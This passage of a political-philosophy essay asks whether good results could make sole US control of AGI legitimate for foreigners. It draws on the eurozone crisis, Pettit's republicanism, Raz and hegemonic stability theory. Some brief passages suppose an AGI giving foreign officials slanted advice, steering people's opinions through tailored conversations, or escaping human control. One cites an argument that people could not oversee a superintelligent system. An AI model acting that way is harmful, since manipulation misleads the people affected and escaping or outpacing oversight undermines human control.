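| A's favourite (1) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B's favourite (3), with no payments | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B's favourite (3), B and C each pay A one unit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C imposes its favourite (5) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C imposes its favourite (5) and pays A three units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

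B gains from C's rule even though nobody consulted it. A loses three units compared with doing nothing, so results could not justify the policy to A. C could compensate A by paying it three units, but C would then lose three units, the same as under the bargain. With these numbers, C profits from imposing its will only to the extent that it does not compensate A.

The model would favour the hegemon with other numbers. If A were the hegemon, its favourite policy would leave all three better off without any payments. The model also leaves out the time that negotiation takes and the secrecy it sacrifices, which are the subject of premise 4. It does show that a hegemon's benevolence consists partly in paying for consent it doesn't need. Scharpf observes that only a hegemon can impose preferences formed at home on its foreign partners, while every other country must consider what its partners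 want.

### Experts and uncontroversial tasks

Many scholars thought the EU met the standard anyway. Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, described it as a regulatory state that writes rules to make markets more efficient. The EU has little power to tax or spend, so it hardly redistributes anything. He argued that voters need not take part in making rules that raise general welfare without leaving anyone much worse off, and that politicians would only make such rules worse. Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, pointed out that national democracies also leave some decisions to judges and central bankers, and that voters rarely cared much about most of what the EU did.

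An AGI project could use this argument to justify a narrow task, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from making pathogens. The argument would be much harder to use for a project that decided which industries got the best models first.

Scharpf grants that much EU policy was uncontroversial for decades, but he thinks the rules Majone considers efficient produced more losers than his theory allows. Opening state monopolies to competition may have helped telephone customers, but it also destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. Scharpf agrees with Moravcsik that the EU has more checks against abuse than most national constitutions. These checks constrain the bodies that pass EU laws, but they hardly constrain the ECB or the European Court of Justice, which interprets the treaties.

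The comparison with national central banks also fails because the ECB's rules are much harder to change. A simple majority in the German parliament could have rewritten the Bundesbank's statute. According to Scharpf, chancellors from Konrad Adenauer to Helmut Kohl left it alone only because the public supported the bank. The Bundesbank's independence was legitimate partly because elected politicians could have ended it. By contrast, changing the ECB's mandate takes a treaty amendment that every member state must ratify. Schäfer (2006) similarly holds that governments can safely hand tasks to bodies with weak democratic credentials only if those bodies' decisions are reversible and don't change who gets what.

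Andreas Føllesdal and Simon Hix answered Majone and Moravcsik in 2006 with a more basic objection. People work out what they want from government partly by hearing rival parties argue about it. Without an opposition that offers alternatives, nobody can tell whether EU policy follows people's interests, and officials have no strong reason to keep following them. A benevolent hegemon would have a worse version of this problem, because foreigners would never have debated its choices with it. Defenders can reply that some interests are obvious without electoral debate, such as Kenyans' interest in avoiding a pandemic. But Kenyans might well disagree with Americans, and with each other, about how much surveillance of their laboratories or internet traffic to accept in return for that protection.

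Foreigners who have no vote could still benefit from what Vivien Schmidt calls throughput, the quality of decision-making itself. Schmidt argues that input, output and throughput can reinforce one another, so we don't have to choose between them. For example, if American officials had to publish their reasons for decisions about AGI and answer complaints from abroad, they might hear about mistakes sooner. A defender of premise 4 would have to weigh gains like this against the drawbacks of participation.

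### A government of governments

Before the euro crisis, few Europeans protested against EU policies, which is odd if the EU had as little legitimacy as its critics claimed. Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy*, conceded that his arguments had been "somewhat inconclusive" because they focused on the European level and neglected the member states.

Scharpf's later explanation is that the EU governs governments, and those governments deal directly with citizens. An Irish farmer deals with Irish officials and courts, and often doesn't know that a rule came from Brussels. If she dislikes the rule, she can vote against Irish ministers. Those ministers either helped make it or had predecessors who joined the EU knowing its laws, and they have to defend it or risk losing votes at the next election. Knowing this, they try to avoid European policies that would cause uproar at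 home. Scharpf calls this "legitimacy intermediation" and considers it a poor substitute for democratic self-government but the best available.

Defenders of a US-controlled AGI could use this. Brazil could license American AGI services, regulate them under Brazilian law and answer to Brazilian voters for the results. Scharpf notes that outside the EU, international decisions have no direct force in national law, so the agreement of accountable national governments remains a sound basis for them. Foreigners would then not need a vote in Washington, because their own governments would control how American AGI was used in their countries. The arrangement depends on those governments being able to refuse, and the euro crisis is a test case for what happens when governments can't.

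### The crisis as a test

The ECB had to keep prices stable with one interest rate for very different economies. In the euro's first decade, that rate was too high for Germany, which had a long recession, and too low for Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, where cheap credit fed excessive borrowing and property bubbles. After the financial crash of 2008, credit became scarce and public deficits rose sharply, and by early 2010 investors doubted that Greece could pay its debts.

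On Scharpf's reading, the ECB caused much of this while doing what its mandate required. Governments had adopted the mandate unanimously, and parliaments or referendums had ratified it after much debate. The mistake was to believe that a common currency would make the economies converge, despite warnings from several economists, mostly American. So a policy can produce bad results without any abuse of power. An AGI project whose managers sincerely wanted to help the world could make the same kind of error, and foreigners would depend on Americans to notice it.

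Eurozone governments lent Greece, Portugal and others money on conditions, which the Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund monitored together. The borrowers had to cut budgets, lay off public workers and raise consumption taxes while their economies were already shrinking. The lenders had their own motives, since a Greek bankruptcy could have brought down French and German banks. They also had to answer to the taxpayers guaranteeing the loans, which is a democratic reason for demanding conditions.

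National governments could no longer shield the EU from its citizens. Scharpf describes how, before Portugal's 2011 election, every party with a chance of governing had to promise to carry out the lenders' programme whatever the result. Greek governments passed cuts that foreign officials had specified in detail, and were not permitted to call a referendum. Greek voters could see that Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, had helped to write the terms, but they could not vote against her. Greece eventually held a referendum in July 2015, after its banks closed because the ECB would not increase the emergency credit that kept them running. About 61 percent of voters rejected the lenders' terms, but within days their government accepted a programme at least as strict.

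The crisis also widened the EU's powers. Under rules from 2011, the Commission watches figures such as house prices and private debt, tells governments how to correct them, and can propose penalties that take effect unless a large majority of governments objects. Scharpf complains that no general rule limits what the Commission may demand, and that governments don't directly control most of the figures. The Commission used these powers cautiously, and a decade later no country had paid a fine under the rules, though a stricter Commission could still have used them.

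In July 2012, Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The ECB then offered to buy unlimited amounts of troubled countries' bonds if they accepted a rescue programme. It never bought any bonds under this scheme, because the promise was enough to calm investors. Spain's ten-year borrowing cost fell from above 7 percent that July to about 4 percent at the end of 2013. But around a quarter of the workforce in both Spain and Greece was still unemployed in 2013, so the benefits reached governments and banks well before they reached people who had lost their jobs.

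### Two readings of the rescue

Scharpf concluded that the rescue had destroyed the old basis of the EU's legitimacy without replacing it. Voters had no control over the policies, and after more than two years of failure, the claim that the policies worked had lost most of its plausibility. He thought that creditor countries had lost control of their own decisions just as surely, since their parliaments had to approve guarantees they could hardly refuse. He allowed that Germany and Finland may be exceptions, because their governments had shaped the agreements or won special terms. In *Monetary Union, Fiscal Crisis and the Preemption of Democracy* (2011), he had already predicted that the rescue would deepen political alienation in both rescued and rescuing countries.

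A kinder reading gives more weight to what happened next. Scharpf finished his 2012 paper in July, too early to judge Draghi's promise. He had criticised the rescue for not letting the ECB act as a lender of last resort to governments, a role that Draghi's promise came close to giving it. The promise reassured investors when elected governments had failed to. German citizens challenged the bond scheme in their constitutional court, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice. That court upheld the scheme in 2015. The ECB therefore faced some judicial review, though voters could not dismiss its president. Most Greeks wanted to keep the euro throughout the crisis, which suggests that they thought leaving would be worse.

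Surveys support parts of both readings. In Eurobarometer, the EU's own opinion survey, the share of people who said they tended not to trust the EU rose between 2007 and late 2012 from 23 to 72 percent in Spain and from 36 to 59 percent in Germany. Poor results could explain the rise in Spain, but not easily the one in Germany, where unemployment fell over those years. Germans may have resented paying for other countries or disliked how leaders made the decisions, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these.

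Trust across the EU fell from 57 percent in 2007 to 31 percent in the spring of 2013, most of a year after Draghi's promise began to work. By 2021 it had recovered to about 50 percent. This slow recovery gives some support to the view that results eventually win people over, although much else had changed by then, including the creation of a large common fund to repair the damage from the pandemic. Greece remained among the least trusting members. These figures measure only sociological legitimacy. If a Greek pensioner came to trust the ECB again, that would not show that it had the right to let her bank close.

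### The same conditions applied to AGI

A US-controlled AGI most easily meets the condition of a shared problem. No country can protect itself alone from engineered diseases or from AI systems that escape human control, and everybody has a lasting interest in avoiding both. This common interest is probably broader than any the EU began with. Countries' interests overlap less on who gets the best models, whose workers AGI replaces first, and how much freedom to give up for safety. Americans and Indonesians also have much less of a common identity than Germans and Danes, so there is little reason to expect either to accept heavy sacrifices for the other.

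Congress and the courts can restrain a president, and journalists can expose an agency's abuses, but these safeguards mainly protect Americans. An Indonesian can't vote for Congress, and in 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no right to free speech under the American constitution. EU citizens could bring complaints about the ECB before a court with judges from every member state. The data centres abroad and the divided encryption keys in the AGI plans described earlier would partly fill this gap, though a national project would not have to accept them.

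The requirement that nobody lose without compensation would be hard to meet. Suppose that AGI takes over the work of call centres in Manila. The workers might still be better off if AGI also gave them much better medical care and their government received enough money to replace their wages. The dividend that MacAskill's plan reserves for outsiders would at first be far too small for that. The EU often resolved such conflicts with money, much of it from Germany, and Scharpf notes that these payments bought the agreement of governments that could otherwise have blocked a deal. Foreign governments would have much less power to block decisions in Washington, so compensation would depend more on American good will.

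Elected politicians must also be able to reverse what the experts do. For Americans, an AGI agency could resemble the Bundesbank, since Congress could change its mandate. Foreigners would be in a weaker position than Europeans under the ECB, because European parliaments at least ratified the ECB's mandate. Defenders can partly answer this objection with treaties. A country that agreed to give up training frontier models in return for access would have consented through its own government, as eurozone members did. Its later governments would still need a way to leave without ruining the country, and Greece discovered how damaging leaving can become once banks and wages depend on the system.

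EU membership did not let Greece escape its lenders' conditions, although its ministers sat in the EU's councils and the head of its central bank sat on the ECB's governing council. Defenders of US control could fairly conclude that seats are worth less than their advocates think, but the seats were still worth something. In July 2015, the German finance ministry suggested that Greece might leave the euro for at least five years. France and Italy opposed the idea, eurozone leaders argued through the night with the Greek prime minister present, and Greece kept the euro. A government that wanted to stop the US from cutting off its access to AGI would have no such meeting to attend unless the US chose to hold one.

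## Whether good results can justify power that nobody abroad can check

A government with no such meeting to attend would have to rely on American good will. Defenders of US control can answer that this is fine as long as the good will lasts. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the Republican Party) disagree, because they think people who depend on someone's good will are unfree even if it lasts.

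### The kindly master

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes a slave who may spend his days as he likes, but only because his kindly master allows it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the master mostly leaves his slaves alone but could start whipping them on a whim. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, being free meant not having a boss.

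Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known modern version of the common view that freedom means not being interfered with, and he compared free choice to a row of open doors. Pettit objects that open doors are worth little if a doorkeeper can shut them whenever he likes. Berlin had pointed out that a prisoner can't become free by learning to enjoy prison. In earlier work, Pettit used this point against Berlin. He argued that if non-interference were enough, a slave could free himself by flattering his master into leaving him alone. Likewise, a government that kept its access to AGI by praising the American president would be free only in the sense that nobody was interfering with it.

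Applied to AGI, the republican argument runs:

1. Anyone who can interfere in another person's choices at will dominates that person, even without ever interfering.
2. A foreign power can dominate a whole people in this way, through the government that acts for them.
3. If the United States alone controlled AGI, it could withdraw the benefits or use AGI against other countries at will.
4. So the United States would dominate people abroad, however well it treated them.
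5. A power that dominates people has no right to rule them.

Conclusion: good results can't make US control of AGI legitimate abroad.

Pettit (2016) makes the claim about whole peoples in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*. He thinks dominating a government is bad because a government that has to please an outside power can't fully answer to its own citizens, not because it is bad in itself. He also imagines a benevolent colonial government that protects its subjects well from each other but is under no pressure to keep doing so. Anyone who relies on premise 3, that the United States would go on delivering good results when it no longer had to, is asking foreigners to accept the position of those subjects.

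On Pettit's account, the degree of domination depends on how willing the stronger party is to interfere, how lasting its advantage is, how it can interfere and how much it would lose by interfering. It could interfere by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misleading people about it. Washington could cut Kenya off from a model, as it cut off all foreign nationals in June 2026. It could make access depend on how Kenya votes at the United Nations, or have the model give Kenyan officials slanted advice. A copy of the weights in Nairobi would make a cut-off much harder, but it would not help against slanted advice if the slant was in the weights.

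### Withdrawing a gift

A defender could object that ending a gift isn't interference, so an aunt who can stop sending birthday money doesn't dominate her nephew. Pettit partly agrees, since an offer that one can refuse adds an option without removing any. But he thinks an offer that nobody can refuse reduces freedom, even if it is welcome. He also counts it as interference when an international agency threatens to withhold important assistance unless a country adopts a policy.

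Other countries could be free to refuse AGI services at first and lose that freedom later. In its first year, an American diagnostic system would give Ghana an extra option. After ten years, Ghana may have stopped training radiologists, and a threat to switch the system off could then sway its decisions on trade or defence. So the objection that countries can refuse holds for luxuries and recent benefits, but not for services that a country has reorganised itself around. It also doesn't apply to using AGI against other countries, for example to break into their power grids.

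### Authority as a service

The best argument that results can confer a right to give orders is the normal justification thesis, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under this thesis, someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by working things out yourself. The authority doesn't need to be elected, and it may cover only some people or some subjects.

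Suppose that a health ministry chooses the right policy 70 percent of the time, and an American agency using AGI chooses the right one for that country 90 percent of the time. If the ministry follows the agency only when it agrees, it is still right only 70 percent of the time. To do better, it has to follow advice that it thinks is wrong. Results alone therefore give the ministry a content-independent reason to follow the agency, which is the kind of reason that legitimacy requires.

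Raz's account also limits the defense. The 90 percent has to measure success by the ministry's own reasons, such as its patients' health, not Washington's. Raz also held that the thesis applies only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. Most people would take a pharmacist's word on a dose but not on whom to marry. Countries also have matters where deciding for themselves is more important, such as what schools teach, how much surveillance to accept and perhaps how fast machines should replace workers. An AGI might give excellent advice on all of these without anyone having a duty to follow it.

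People also need some way to tell whether an authority is serving them. According to Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Raz confines his thesis to cases where people can independently judge the authority's performance. Rost argues that people governed directly by a superintelligent AI might be unable to judge something so much more capable than themselves. Foreigners under a US-controlled AGI would face a milder version of this problem. A ministry could check whether a vaccine worked, but would find it much harder to check whether advice on a trade treaty had subtly favoured American exporters, especially if it had only the same AGI to check with.

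Even where Raz's thesis applies, it supports less than the defense needs. A doctor who reliably gives good advice doesn't gain the right to own the only hospital. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". Raz avoids this fallacy by tying authority to the service it provides, but that also limits what his thesis can justify. It can justify a public health instruction, for example, without justifying sole control of AGI.

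### Outcomes alone

Richard Arneson, an American philosopher, defends a more radical view. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that we should judge political arrangements only by their outcomes. A vote is a small amount of power over other people, and he thinks nobody has a basic right to such power. It must be justified by the arrangement working out better, for everyone it affects, than the alternatives. He therefore favours democracy where it produces the best results.

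On this view, foreigners would have no complaint against a US-controlled AGI if it really produced better results than any feasible alternative. But Americans would also have no basic right to control AGI, just as Kenyans would have no basic right to a say over it. And because Arneson counts justice and the protection of rights among the outcomes that matter, making the world richer on average would not be enough to justify US control.

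Outcomes also include what happens later. Suppose that sole US control would bring the world 100 units of benefit a year, but with a 4 percent chance each year that the US turns permanently selfish, after which foreigners get nothing. Shared control would bring only 80 units because it is slower, but its yearly chance of collapse is 1 percent. Sole control has the higher expected yearly benefit for the first seven years, and shared control does after that. By year 25, the expected benefit is 36 units under sole control and 62 under shared control. These numbers are invented, and with a smaller risk of betrayal, sole control would stay ahead for much longer. Still, someone who cares only about results may want checks on power, though this depends heavily on premise 3.

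Pettit would call a hegemon's subjects unfree even if it were certain to stay benevolent and governed better than anyone else could, while Arneson would see nothing wrong with it. Since nobody can be certain of this about the United States or any other country, they disagree less about what to do in practice than about theory.

### A middle standard

Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard of legitimacy between requiring everyone's consent and judging by results alone. They think legitimacy should demand less than justice, because people disagree about justice and because progress toward it needs working institutions. Their standard has three criteria for an institution's conduct, and the more fully an institution meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane wrote for multilateral bodies, but Keohane later adapted the standard to places with neither a strong government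 nor a democratic public.

Minimal moral acceptability requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice, which mainly means violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. A US-controlled AGI could pass this test fairly easily by not attacking or starving anyone. Refusing to share AGI would not automatically fail it. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assigning an institution a duty just because it has the resources to carry it out. Suddenly switching off a system that a country used to distribute food would be much harder to excuse.

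Whether a US-controlled AGI meets Buchanan and Keohane's standard of comparative benefit depends mostly on whether a coalition of democracies is feasible. They don't require the best possible institution, but they think one that refuses to make obvious improvements gives people reason to doubt its competence or sincerity.

**Institutional integrity.** An institution loses legitimacy if its conduct differs grossly and repeatedly from its own rules and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. They also cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending rules in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. An AGI project could fail this test if it promised access to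 every country that followed its safety rules and then overlooked violations by American allies. Buchanan and Keohane see integrity as evidence that an institution will keep delivering as its goals change, whereas comparative benefit measures only present performance. Integrity is therefore the most relevant criterion for premise 3, but a project that doesn't exist yet has no record to judge.

A purely national project would fail Buchanan and Keohane's further test, the continuing consent of democracies. A project like MacAskill's could pass it if the members had regular chances to reaffirm the treaty, one method Buchanan and Keohane suggest. Even then, consent would not be enough. They note that weak states hardly join the World Trade Organization voluntarily, since staying out would hurt them so much. Staying out of an AGI project might hurt them far more. Rich democracies could also consent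 to terms that harm people in poor countries.

Finally, outsiders need enough information to judge all this. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic examine the car, and think we may assume the worst of both. Their presumption in favour of openness is strong but not absolute, and an AGI project has good reasons to hide its weights and some of its methods. Outsiders don't need those to judge the project, which could still publish its rules for foreign access, its reasons for refusing a country and the results of outside audits.

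So a national project could meet the minimal moral standard, and perhaps the comparative one, but would still be presumed illegitimate. Its defenders would have to rely on the exception for cases where the alternatives are grim.

### Who says what counts as a good result

Anyone who judges power by results needs to know which results are good. This is easy for a vaccine, because nearly everyone wants to avoid the disease. But an AGI that could do most economically useful work would advise people on raising children, treating the dying, dividing an inheritance and reporting on a disputed border. It would need a default approach to each, and reasonable people in Texas, Lagos and Jakarta disagree about many of them. If Americans both chose the defaults and judged the results, the judgment would not be independent.

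One reply is to count only benefits that almost everyone accepts, such as survival, health and income. Buchanan and Keohane similarly rely on the least controversial rights. This approach works for a project with a narrow purpose, such as detecting engineered pathogens. It doesn't work well for AGI in general, because the shared benefits come with contested choices. People could be healthier and richer and still resent what the system taught their children.

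A better reply is to let users and governments adjust the system's values. An Indonesian school could then run a model that follows Indonesian rules. This would remove much of the disagreement, but someone in the United States would still decide what users may adjust. Some choices also can't vary by country, such as whether the system helps one state spy on another. For these choices, Buchanan and Keohane's answer is that outsiders must be able to challenge an institution's goals as well as its performance. A foreign government might accept the project's goal of preventing AI-assisted terrorism but dispute its definition of terrorism. Such a challenge is a form of participation, even without a vote or a veto.

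### Approval as evidence

Foreigners' approval, which defenders might say settles the matter, proves little if the power in question produced it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams called this the critical theory principle in his posthumous essay collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). If coercive power makes people accept a justification for that power, their acceptance doesn't count in its favour.

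Suppose a 2045 poll finds that 80 percent of Kenyans approve of American control. If they approve because malaria has disappeared, the poll is good evidence that the arrangement serves them, even though American power caused their approval. The poll is very poor evidence if they approve because the American system writes their news and tutors their children in ways that favour Washington. A reasonable test is whether Kenyans would still approve if they knew exactly what had led them to approve.

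Steering people's opinions isn't coercion in the ordinary sense, so Williams's principle may not strictly apply. Pettit's account covers this case, because he treats deception and manipulation as interference. Propaganda posed the same problem long before AI, but an AGI, unlike a newspaper, could hold a private conversation with each person and adjust its arguments to the replies.

The usual protection is independent information from journalists, universities and groups that monitor powerful institutions. Buchanan and Keohane think such groups can restrain an institution even though they know less than it does, because its officials can't predict when someone will put the scattered evidence together. AGI could strengthen these groups by making evidence much easier to analyse, but if they all used the American system, they might all miss the same things. Rost similarly argues that under superintelligent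 government, checks that normally work independently would weaken together, because each relies on people's ability to oversee the system. Foreign approval would therefore mean more if people also had access to AI that the United States did not control.

### Alternatives that also dominate

The most important reply to the republican argument is that every available alternative also dominates someone. A Chinese-led AGI would dominate the rest of the world, including the United States, and a coalition of nine countries would dominate everyone outside it. Even without AGI, large states have a lot of power over small ones. Wood argues in *Republican International Relations* that people can be fully free from domination only if all nations are equally powerful or a global sovereign protects the weak ones. Neither condition is likely to be met before AGI exists.

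This reply defeats the claim that domination always rules out legitimacy, which would mean that no powerful state has ever been legitimate in its dealings abroad. Pettit admits that the world falls far short of his ideal and that we may have to aim for an approximation. But the reply doesn't show that all the alternatives are equally bad. A coalition whose members can stop each other dominates fewer people than a single state does, and probably dominates outsiders less severely. So defenders of sole US control still need premise 4. If that premise is true, other countries may have good reason not to obstruct the United States, but only until a better arrangement becomes possible.

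A second defense is that US power would free people from domination at home. AGI might make poor workers less dependent on their employers, or weaken a dictator. These are real gains for freedom, and Pettit agrees that people need health, income and information to make free choices. But *The domination of states* rejects the idea that such gains can justify dominating a state, because this reasoning treats domination as a series of separate acts and not as a standing relationship. The article also disputes Pettit's view that only states that represent their people can object to outside domination, since whoever dominates a state also limits its people's power to set up a different one. On the article's view, Iranians could welcome help against their government and still object to being under Washington's power.

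Some critics think the republican ideal is impossible because any large enough group could band together against any individual, so everybody would always be dominated by somebody. This may be a serious problem for the theory, but it doesn't help a hegemon much. Strangers would first have to organise and agree on a victim, whereas a government that controls AGI is already organised. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) takes up a different challenge, the philosopher Niko Kolodny's doubt that non-domination should be so central to deciding what states ought to do. Kolodny emphasises the objection to being someone's inferior, and foreigners who had to petition Washington for access to AGI could make that objection too.

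Consent by treaty is the strongest reply, because it can reduce domination instead of only excusing it. Pettit treats limits that a people has chosen to accept, for instance in a treaty, differently from limits that others impose. He also denies that countries are entitled to harm others. A worldwide ban on training dangerous models need not dominate anyone, provided that it binds the United States too and that other countries help enforce it. This reasoning doesn't cover a ban that exempts the country enforcing it. Nor does it cover a treaty that has become too damaging to leave, as Greece found with the euro, because the original signature is then weak evidence that the country still agrees.

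## The American-led order after 1945

The period after the Second World War is the closest there has been to a test of premises 2 and 3, which are predictions about how a very powerful United States would treat other countries. In 1945 the United States accounted for roughly half of the world's industrial output and was the only country with atomic bombs. It then paid for much of Western Europe's recovery, opened its market to former enemies and protected countries that could not have held off the Soviet Union alone. Governments in Western Europe and Japan accepted its leadership, although their citizens had no vote in American elections.

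### Kindleberger's list

Charles Kindleberger worked on the Marshall Plan as an American official before he became an economic historian, and he arrived at hegemonic stability theory by studying a decade in which nobody led. His book *The World in Depression* (1973) asks why the slump of 1929 became so wide, deep and long. Britain had steadied the world economy before 1914 but no longer could. The United States could have done so and was unwilling. In the passage that the blog *IR Folks from Times Past* (2012) quotes, Kindleberger named three tasks that a leading state should have carried out. The fuller list in MDWiki's *Charles P. Kindleberger* has five:

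1. keep its market fairly open to goods that producers can't sell elsewhere;
2. keep up long-term lending abroad, preferably lending more during slumps;
3. keep exchange rates fairly stable;
4. get governments to coordinate their economic policies;
5. lend during a financial panic, when nobody else will.

*The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) describes what happened without such a state. After the 1929 crash, New York banks cut off the credit that financed imports such as coffee, rubber and copper. The prices of these goods fell by 10 to 25 percent, badly hurting the countries that exported them. More than forty countries retaliated against the American tariff of 1930. In 1931 a banking collapse spread from Austria to Germany, Britain and Japan, and then back to the United States. The new Bank for International Settlements tried to raise loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank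 of England said it was too weak to lend more, and neither the Americans nor the French saw the problem as theirs.

This history helps the defense less than it might seem to. In 1931 the United States had the means to lead and chose not to, so an advantage in AGI would not guarantee that Washington used it to benefit anyone else. Kindleberger also hesitated to credit American leadership alone for the better decades after 1945, since economists had learned a good deal from the Depression.

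He does offer support for premise 4, the claim that the drawbacks of foreign participation outweigh its benefits. A lender of last resort may have to act within hours, and he thought the International Monetary Fund (IMF) decided too slowly for that. An AGI project that detected an engineered virus might be in the same position. But he thought the ideal instrument was a network of standing agreements between central banks to lend each other currency, and partners can agree in advance who may act in an emergency. He saw that one leading central bank could weaken the network by holding back, but a hegemon can hold back too.

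### A public good worth 100

The theory rests on a free-rider problem. Suppose a stable trading system is worth 100 to the world. The hegemon gains 30, four medium-sized states gain 15 each, and a hundred small states share the remaining 10. No country can stop another from benefiting.

If the system is worth 30 to the hegemon and 70 to everyone else, and it costs 20, the hegemon pays for it alone because it still comes out 10 ahead. The others get their 70 for free. If the system costs 40, the hegemon would lose 10 by paying alone, so it doesn't pay, even though the world as a whole would be 60 better off. Small states gain only 0.1 each, so they will never offer to cover the difference.

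A self-interested hegemon does a great deal of good without caring about other countries. This is the theory's main appeal to a defender, because premise 2 then doesn't require the United States to be especially kind. But such a hegemon stops when doing more would no longer benefit it on balance, however much other countries would gain.

Snidal (1985) made two corrections in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*. One is that a few middling states can sometimes provide the good themselves. If the good costs 40 and each of four states gains 15 from it, three of them could provide it by contributing 13.3 each. If one of the three dropped out, the other two would gain only 30 between them, less than the cost, and the system would collapse, so each has a reason to stay. But the fourth state benefits for free, so each state would prefer that the other three provide the good.

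Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, studied this kind of quarrel in a model of the United States, the European Community and Japan, where either one hegemon or two joint leaders can supply the good. In one version the three have 90 units of size between them and the good costs 4.2. A power with more than 42 units can supply it alone. If two have 40 units each, they can supply it together, but the model also allows an outcome where nobody does. If all three have 30 units each, nobody supplies it, because no pair is big enough to cover both the good and the work of coordinating. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, which is about the G7 democracies, argues that several powers can lead together only if some institution makes them keep their promises. A coalition of democracies could therefore build AGI under some conditions, a possibility premise 4's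 defenders tend to underrate, but its members might also bargain until the effort failed.

Snidal also points out that a hegemon strong enough to supply the good may be strong enough to make others pay for it, and could then charge them more than they gain.

| How countries pay for the good | Cost | Hegemon's net gain | Everyone else's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hegemon pays alone | 20 | 10 | 70 |
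| The hegemon would have to pay alone, so nobody does | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The hegemon pays 25 and the others pay 15 | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| Three middling states pay | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| The hegemon pays 40 and collects 80 from the others | 40 | 70 | −10 |

The last three arrangements produce the same total gain of 60 and an equally stable trading system, so someone who looked only at whether the order was open and stable could not tell them apart. Yet in the last one, everyone except the hegemon would be better off with no system at all. Snidal concluded that a hegemon's decline may leave the world better off, and the others with a fairer share, than at the hegemon's peak.

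Hausken and Plümper argue that a hegemon pays for a public good alone if forcing others to contribute would cost more than they would contribute. Otherwise it forces them to contribute, and coercion becomes more likely as the good gets more expensive. They were not writing about AI, but AGI could plausibly make it easier to monitor other governments and punish them. In that case, their reasoning implies a less generous hegemon.

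### Goods that the holder can refuse

In the example, the hegemon could not benefit itself without benefiting everyone. The holder of an AI model, however, can refuse others access. Suppose the United States spends 20 on an AGI that is worth 30 to Americans and would be worth 70 to foreigners. It can use the system only at home, gaining 10 and giving foreigners nothing. It can sell them access for 69, leaving them with a gain of 1. It can also charge its friends little and its critics a lot, and it can charge its enemies any price or refuse them access. The argument that self-interest makes a hegemon generous no longer applies directly, because the United States can benefit from the system without sharing the benefits.

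Trade can have some of the same effects. A supplier that can charge users avoids the free-rider problem, so a system that costs 40 might get built after all. An American company would also lose money by turning customers away. But how much the customers gain depends on competition. If two suppliers of equal quality compete for the same hospital, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price approaches the cost of running the model. A sole supplier has no such reason, and the benevolent-hegemon defense is usually a defense of sole control.

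Protection from shared dangers would still be a public good. Americans would gain so much from preventing a pandemic that they would probably pay for it alone, as in the first row of the table. So Kindleberger's logic supports the promise of protection in premise 2 far better than the promise of shared wealth.

Critics have also asked whether the postwar economic order was a public good. The political scientist John Conybeare pointed out in 1984 that a country can close its market to one partner and leave it open to another, which makes free trade excludable. Hausken and Plümper accept this, but observe that excluding a country requires a deliberate political act, monitoring and enforcement, so open trade comes close to a public good as long as no country takes these steps.

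Gowa (1989) argues in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that the critics overstate their case. She cites two estimates of what free trade cost Britain in the nineteenth century, when it was large enough to profit from tariffs. Donald McCloskey put the loss at 4 percent of national income at most, and Douglas Irwin put it at about half a percent in the very short run. Irwin also found that Britain gained overall once he counted the foreign tariff cuts that followed its example. A hegemon can afford losses of that size. Refusing AI access would usually be much easier than refusing trade, since the supplier can close a foreign account in minutes without customs officers.

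### Explanations of why allies accepted it

The United States could have withheld much of what it gave after 1945, and scholars disagree about why it didn't and why its allies accepted its lead.

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) treats the order as a bargain. A country that has just won a great war has a temporary advantage. It can exploit the advantage, go home, or bind itself to rules that also bind everyone else. If it binds itself, weaker states have less to fear, and the winner gets an order that will still suit it after it has declined. Weaker states will believe the winner's commitment only if they have some voice and the rules are hard to escape. NATO, the IMF and the trade agreements provided the rules. Allies had a voice partly through seats in those bodies and partly through the openness of American government, which let their diplomats lobby Congress, talk to rival agencies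 and read about most disputes in the newspapers.

If Ikenberry is right, allies accepted American power because they had some influence over it, even if they could rarely outvote it. In the IMF, for instance, the United States began with about a third of the votes. The postwar order would then be poor evidence that a hegemon can be legitimate through good results alone.

The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the American-led order an "empire by invitation" in 1986. Western European governments often wanted American money and troops more than Washington wanted to send them. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, pressed for the alliance that became NATO. Because these governments were elected, their invitations are better evidence of consent than most empires had. But they invited the United States in because they feared the Soviet Union, and they accepted American power as an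 alternative to Soviet power. Not every country invited American power, and in 1954 the CIA helped to overthrow the elected government of Guatemala.

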